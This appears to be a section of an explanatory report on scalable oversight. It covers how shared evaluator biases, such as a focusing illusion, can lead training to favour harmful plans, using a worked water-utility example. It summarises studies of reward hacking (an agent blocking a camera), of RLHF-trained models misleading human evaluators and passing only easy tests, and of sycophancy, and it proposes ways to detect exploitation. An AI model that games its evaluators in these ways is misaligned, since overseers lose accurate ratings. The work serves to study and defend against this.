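AI systems could help by pointing out what evaluators miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for computer code, but the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

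A bug is easier to confirm than a neglected loss, because a programmer can run the faulty line of code once someone points it out. An evaluator who reads in a critique of the sensor plan that nobody will repair slow wear will agree, but may still give the wear half the weight it deserves. The critique would be more useful if it also included the expected loss from wear, 1.2 units a year for ten years, or 12 in all, and showed where the figure came from.

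In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The system arguing against the sensor plan would have good reason to bring up the wear, because it is the best argument against the plan.

Experiments on AI debate have had mixed results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while AI debaters who could read them argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. The judges again did better with a debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but not consistently when both had the same information.

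Evaluators of the sensor plan already know that pipes wear out. Debate has helped judges most reliably when they needed facts, and there is less evidence that it helps them give the right weight to facts they already know.

A further problem arises when judges all make the same mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, examined this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). If judges answer 99 out of 100 questions correctly and all get the same one wrong, a debate about a question picked at random would go wrong only 1% of the time. But a debater who knew the judges' weakness could steer every debate to the one they get wrong.

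Evaluators of the sensor plan have trouble comparing one large gain with many small losses. A dishonest debater could describe the wear as 0.1 units a month, which is true but sounds trivial beside a saving of 10. An honest debater would need to overcome this difficulty, perhaps by describing the same wear as a total of 12 units. In the focusing model, evaluators who compare 10 with 12 reject the plan. Debate could therefore help if the honest debater thinks of the clearer description and the judge accepts it.

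### Who writes the list

More simply, a model could help by listing the background conditions a plan depends on. A model that has read a lot about water engineering would probably include wear on the pipes. But the list would also direct evaluators' attention, and the 2001 disability study shows that a list can direct attention badly.

People tend to give more weight to anything on a list, as the fault-tree experiments showed, even if it matters very little. Suppose a plan brings benefits of 5.8 units and carries eight small risks, each with an expected harm of 0.1 units, so its net value is 5 units. If a model lists all eight risks and the evaluator counts each as 1 unit, the score is 5.8 − 8 = −2.2, and the evaluator rejects a good plan.

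A list that leaves something out can also do harm, as the incomplete fault tree did with the garage mechanics. If a model's list for the sensor plan covered hackers, dead batteries and false alarms but not wear, an evaluator might work through it carefully and approve the plan with more confidence than before.

No author can avoid this entirely, because every list leaves most things out. But developers could make the list less likely to repeat the proposal's emphasis. They could describe to the model how the utility runs now, without mentioning the proposal, and ask what keeps the water flowing. The answer should include inspections, because the description wouldn't mention the plan to end them. This method is similar to the football fans' diary.

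Evaluators could also write their own lists before seeing the model's, then look more closely at any condition that appears on only one of the two. If each item needed an estimate of the harm it could cause and the evidence for it, evaluators would be less likely to give trivial risks more weight just because they were listed. Developers could test these steps with an experiment on old plans like the one described earlier.

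### A review form for the sensor plan

The table shows how these ideas might be combined in a form for the water utility, assuming that inspectors repair 60 worn joints a year and that each repair prevents damage worth 0.02 units.

| What the evaluator does | Answer for the sensor plan |
|---|---|
| Describes an ordinary year at the utility, before reading the proposal | Crews read meters, fix bursts, inspect pipes and repair 60 worn joints |
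| Reads the proposal and lists what it would add | Sensors that detect bursts |
| Lists what would stop, and what it used to cost and prevent | Inspections, which cost 10 units in year 1 and prevent 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 units of damage in each later year |
| Looks up similar changes, both for what the plan adds and for what it stops | Results from utilities that installed sensors, and from utilities that ended inspections |
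| Enters every gain and loss in the year it happens | +10 in year 1, then −1.2 in each of years 2 to 11 |
| Adds up the years | 10 − 12 = −2 |

The question about what would stop is the one that exposes the ten yearly losses. The proposal describes ending the inspections as a saving, and this question makes the evaluator ask what the utility was getting for the money. The evaluator has just described an ordinary year, so the answer should come easily.

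Exposing the losses isn't enough to get the score right. An evaluator could write "some extra wear" and still give an overall impression of +4. Entering the losses year by year and adding them up makes this error less likely. The developer could also use the total as the score instead of asking for an impression, but the score would then omit anything the evaluator couldn't put a number on.

The form also depends on a fairly accurate estimate. If the evaluator thought each repair prevented only 0.015 units of damage, the yearly loss would be 0.9 units, the plan would score +1, and the evaluator would approve it. A water engineer with the utility's repair records would be much more likely to estimate the damage accurately than someone who had to guess.

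This form includes questions about gains as well as harm, so the evaluator would count the pipe-replacement programme's later savings in full and reach the correct score of +2. A form with questions only about harm would make evaluators too harsh on plans like this.

The form covers only what a plan adds and what it stops, so it might still miss costs from changes unrelated to the plan, such as a drought that shifts the soil and cracks the pipes. An evaluator who had already decided to approve the plan could also choose figures that support approval. To reduce that risk, the developer could collect the description of an ordinary year before releasing the proposal, and have a different person estimate what each repair is worth.

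## What training does to a systematic rating error

Even a careful review form would leave some error in evaluators' scores. Training then searches for the plans with the highest scores, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because evaluators overrate it. Even large random errors may do little damage, but smaller errors that evaluators share can lead training to the wrong plans.

### Picking the best of 100 plans

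When errors are random, they probably raised the top-scored plan's score, so that score is likely to be too high. But random errors raise the scores of good and bad plans equally, so the winner is still better than average. Some shared errors are also harmless, since the ranking would stay the same if every evaluator added 2 points to every plan. Errors that favour a particular feature cause trouble because the search then collects plans with that feature.

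In this invented example, an AI system proposes 100 plans, each with a true value of *s* + *b*. The salient part, *s*, might be an early saving, and the background part, *b*, might be the effect on the pipes. Both are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for *s* and 2 for *b*. Their correlation is −0.8, so plans with larger savings tend to cause more wear.

One evaluator has a focusing illusion and scores each plan at *s* + 0.2*b*. Another weighs both parts correctly, but random noise with a standard deviation of 2 affects every score. For either evaluator, the expected true value of the top-scored plan is

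(covariance of score and true value ÷ standard deviation of score) × 2.508

where 2.508 is the average highest value among 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The covariance of *s* and *b* is −0.8 × 1 × 2 = −1.6. For the focused evaluator:

variance of score = 1 + (0.2² × 4) + (2 × 0.2 × −1.6) = 0.52

covariance of score and true value = 1 + (1.2 × −1.6) + (0.2 × 4) = −0.12

expected true value = −0.12 ÷ √0.52 × 2.508 ≈ −0.42

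For the noisy evaluator, the covariance equals the variance of the true value, because the noise has nothing to do with the plans:

variance of true value = 1 + 4 + (2 × −1.6) = 1.8

variance of score = 1.8 + 2² = 5.8

expected true value = 1.8 ÷ √5.8 × 2.508 ≈ +1.87

| | Focused evaluator | Noisy evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on a single plan | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Average score of the winning plan | +1.81 | +6.04 |
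| Average true value of the winning plan | −0.42 | +1.87 |
| The same, after averaging 100 such evaluators | −0.42 | +3.33 |

The focused evaluator makes smaller errors than the noisy evaluator but chooses a plan worse than one picked at random. On average, the chosen plan's salient part is worth +2.36 and its background part −2.78. The gap between the two evaluators' choices widens as they search more plans. With 1,000 plans, the focused evaluator's choice is worth −0.54 and the noisy evaluator's +2.42.

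### When the search does harm

The result depends heavily on the correlation between *s* and *b*. If they were unrelated, plans with large savings would be no worse for the pipes than other plans, and the focused evaluator's choice from 100 plans would be worth +4.19, about the same as the noisy evaluator's.

If *w* is the weight the evaluator gives to the background part, σₛ and σ_b are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation, a search makes things worse when

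σₛ² + (1 + *w*)ρσₛσ_b + *w*σ_b² < 0

With the standard deviations above and a weight of 0.2, the search is harmful only if the correlation is below −0.75. With a correlation of −0.8, it is harmful only if the weight is below 0.25. The overtime experiment implied a weight of about one-half. At that weight, the focused evaluator's choice would be worth +2.38, more than the noisy evaluator's, so an illusion as large as the one in the laboratory need not make a search harmful.

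It still could for some sets of plans. Some correlation will satisfy the inequality if the background effects vary more than the salient gains, but by a factor of less than 1/*w*. The background losses must outweigh the gains in reality, but not in the evaluator's score. For a weight of one-half, the factor must be between 1 and 2. The water utility's sensor plan, which loses 12 units to gain 10, is in that range.

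The search does harm only when plans achieve salient gains by causing larger, less noticeable losses. If every candidate plan saved money by cutting maintenance, with the same trade-off between the two, the search would pick the plan with the deepest cut. It would mostly find real improvements if many of the candidates had no hidden downside.

### Random noise in the camera task

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well MONA, their method of short-sighted training on approval, works when the approval contains errors. They used the task in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. They calculated the value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended, then added random noise averaging zero. In one comparison, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the 1 point the agent earned for a box.

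The agent behaved as intended less consistently when the approval was noisier. Even with a lot of noise, the team could find a planning horizon at which the agent did well without hacking its reward. But MONA avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval. Without approval, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task.

The noise overrated some positions and underrated others at random, whereas a focusing illusion would overrate every position that shared some attractive feature. A closer test would add the same bonus to every position in which a box blocks the camera. The agent might then learn to block the camera because the evaluator rated that step highly, even without planning to push in a second box. Heath included a deliberately misspecified version of the approval in later experiments, but reported no separate figures for it.

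### When the score leaves something out

A utility that has already made the easy improvements may be in more danger, because most of the remaining ways to save money cost something elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how badly this can end if the system's objective omits something entirely. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives an AI system a measure that includes only some of them. They assume that:

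- The person's utility changes smoothly, without jumps, and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses more of them.
- The system's measure rises with each attribute it includes, and nobody changes the measure later.
- The system keeps going until its measure is as high as it can get.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.)

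The theorem states that, for any level of utility, however low, the system will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the measure includes and however the system optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the final assumption. Diminishing returns are one common reason for that assumption to hold, because they make each further gain in the measured attributes worth less to the person.

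The theorem has limited relevance to the sensor plan. If worn pipes could do the utility at most 12 units of harm, the damage would stop there. A focusing illusion also gives the background too little weight rather than none.

One of their examples helps to compare the two. A website's value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.07 and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system's measure also included diversity and well-being at a fifth of their proper weight, the total would be 16.6, and at half their proper weight it would be 19.0. In this example, even a small weight on the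 neglected attributes prevents some of the damage.

A small error can do more damage when a system adds up scores over a long period. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or move on to what people really want. If it moves on, it receives a large reward once and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function assigns even a small reward to being at the instrumental goal, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there.

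Approval scores could cause the same problem, because a score for saving money may already include the benefits of spending it later. A system that added up such scores might keep saving and never spend. MONA avoids this problem because it gives an action no credit for later scores.

### Experiments on winning people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

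Training made people approve the models' work more often but barely made that work more correct. The false positive rate in the table is how often people accepted wrong work, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False positives before training | False positives after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
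|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The programming task is the closer match for a focusing illusion. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs also became harder to read, which left people more dependent on their tests. The evaluators were experienced programmers who presumably knew that a program must also handle difficult inputs, but they tested easy ones.

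In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified serious problems with the question task. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check the answer.

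They reran the version with the general reward model, using complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, although accuracy was then barely better than guessing. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

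The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary chatbot training misleads people. But a reward model that isn't given the story resembles an evaluator who can't see ten years of pipe wear. Developers can fix the model's problem by giving it more text, but they can't show an evaluator the outcome of a plan before it happens.

More recent work has focused on sycophancy. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises evidence that people and reward models sometimes prefer polished, agreeable answers to correct ones, and that larger models and more training on human feedback can increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why training can amplify this preference. Whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on the covariance, in the original model's answers, between endorsing the user's belief and earning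 a high learned reward. For small changes, training produces more agreeable answers if they earn a higher average reward than the others.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 plans. The covariance between the background part and the focused evaluator's score is −1.6 + (0.2 × 4) = −0.8, so training on those scores would favour plans that do more damage to the pipes. But people in these experiments weren't asked to weigh an early gain against later losses. The results support the claim that training can amplify a shared preference, but they don't show how strongly it would amplify a focusing illusion.

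### Searching less

Developers can limit the damage by restricting how far a system searches for high scores, often by penalising it for moving far from its original behaviour or by stopping training early. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses methods that choose among a model's answers, including one that maximises the expected score minus such a penalty. It proves an upper limit on these methods' regret, meaning how far they fall short of a better policy.

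Limiting how hard a system optimizes a score works well if the score is a good guide at first and becomes misleading only under heavy optimization. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, the total value rises for a while before it falls, so stopping in time keeps the gain. Limiting optimization works less well for the 100 plans, because the focused evaluator tends to give worse plans higher scores from the start. Choosing the highest-scoring of 2 plans instead of 100 would cut the expected loss from 0.42 to 0.09, but no limit on optimization would turn the loss into a gain.

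Restraint can also prevent real improvement. If savings and wear were unrelated, choosing from 2 plans instead of 100 would reduce the expected value from +4.19 to +0.94. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes this tension between suppressing reward hacking and permitting real improvement. Farquhar and colleagues add that the distance from a system's original behaviour does not measure danger. Developers will also struggle to choose the right penalty if they can't tell when hacking occurs.

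### Choosing evaluators who notice different things

Using diverse evaluators may work better. Suppose a quarter of the evaluators weigh the wear correctly and the rest give it a fifth of its proper weight. The average weight is then 0.4, and the top-scored plan of the 100 is worth +1.50 instead of −0.42. One correct evaluator in sixteen would be enough to bring the expected loss to zero. The gain is larger if evaluators make opposite errors. If half scored plans at *s* + 0.2*b* and the other half at 0.2*s* + *b*, their average would be 0.6 × (*s* + *b*), which ranks every plan correctly.

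A more varied group of raters helps only if its members attend to different things, and people with different backgrounds may still focus on the same large saving at the top of a proposal. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, most evaluators got worse at judging the model's answers after its training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. But the evaluators within each task had similar experience, and the team didn't test whether a more varied group would do better.

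Averaging also matters. If developers took a majority vote, the one correct evaluator in sixteen would usually lose.

### Collecting new ratings

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the system's proposals change. This corrects the model's errors in predicting how evaluators would rate unfamiliar plans, but doesn't correct any focusing illusion the evaluators still have.

Retraining works better if people learn something between rounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can keep making a person better off if the person regularly updates its measure to include the attributes that matter most at that moment. The system must also change the world slowly enough, and must not lower one attribute without using the freed resources to raise another. At the utility, each further year of wear might matter more than the last, so the person should eventually add pipe condition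 to the measure, but only if somebody notices the wear.

They also show that a system does no hidden harm if it leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged. The utility could forbid any plan that reduces maintenance, but it would first have to think of maintenance.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that repeated human input could make matters worse, if each round pushes a system towards agreement. In a more encouraging result from the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues started an agent with a policy that always hacked its reward, then trained it with accurate approval. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. Developers may therefore be able to undo a bad habit once they have accurate scores, but for the sensor plan those scores could arrive ten years late.

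### How to detect a system that exploits attention

If a system's scores rise during training while the true value of its proposals doesn't, the system has learned to benefit from some error in the ratings. To show that the error comes from misplaced attention, researchers would need to shift evaluators' attention without giving them new information.

They could adapt the proposed experiment on old maintenance plans, using plans that the same system produced before and after training. One version of each plan would keep the system's wording, and the other would put the background conditions first. The researchers would also need each plan's true value, perhaps from a simulated utility that includes pipe wear. The results might look like this:

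| Plans from the system | Score with the system's wording | Score with background conditions first | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| After training | +4.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

In these invented results, moving attention lowers the score by 0.2 points before training and by 5 points after it. This 4.8-point increase in the effect, together with the fall in true value, would be strong evidence that the system had come to rely on evaluators' misplaced attention. If the scores rose by the same amount but moving attention made no more difference than before, the system would probably be exploiting something else, such as evaluators' ignorance about pipes.

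The system could have learned to choose plans with downsides that evaluators overlook, or to describe its plans in a way that hides their downsides. To find out which, the researchers could have another person rewrite all the plans in one standard format. If evaluators still overrated the plans produced after training, the choice of plans would be at least partly responsible. If they no longer did, the system's wording would be the more likely cause.

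The researchers could also test the system directly, much as Farquhar and colleagues did when they changed only the nationality on loan applications. They would tell the system how much wear to expect each year and raise that figure until it stopped proposing sensors. A system that weighed the wear correctly would stop once the loss passed 1 unit a year, because ten years of losses would then exceed the saving of 10. One that had learned to give the wear half its proper weight would stop only once the loss passed 2 units a year. If two copies stopped at clearly different yearly losses, and their training had differed only in the order in which evaluators read the same facts, misplaced attention would be the most likely explanation.
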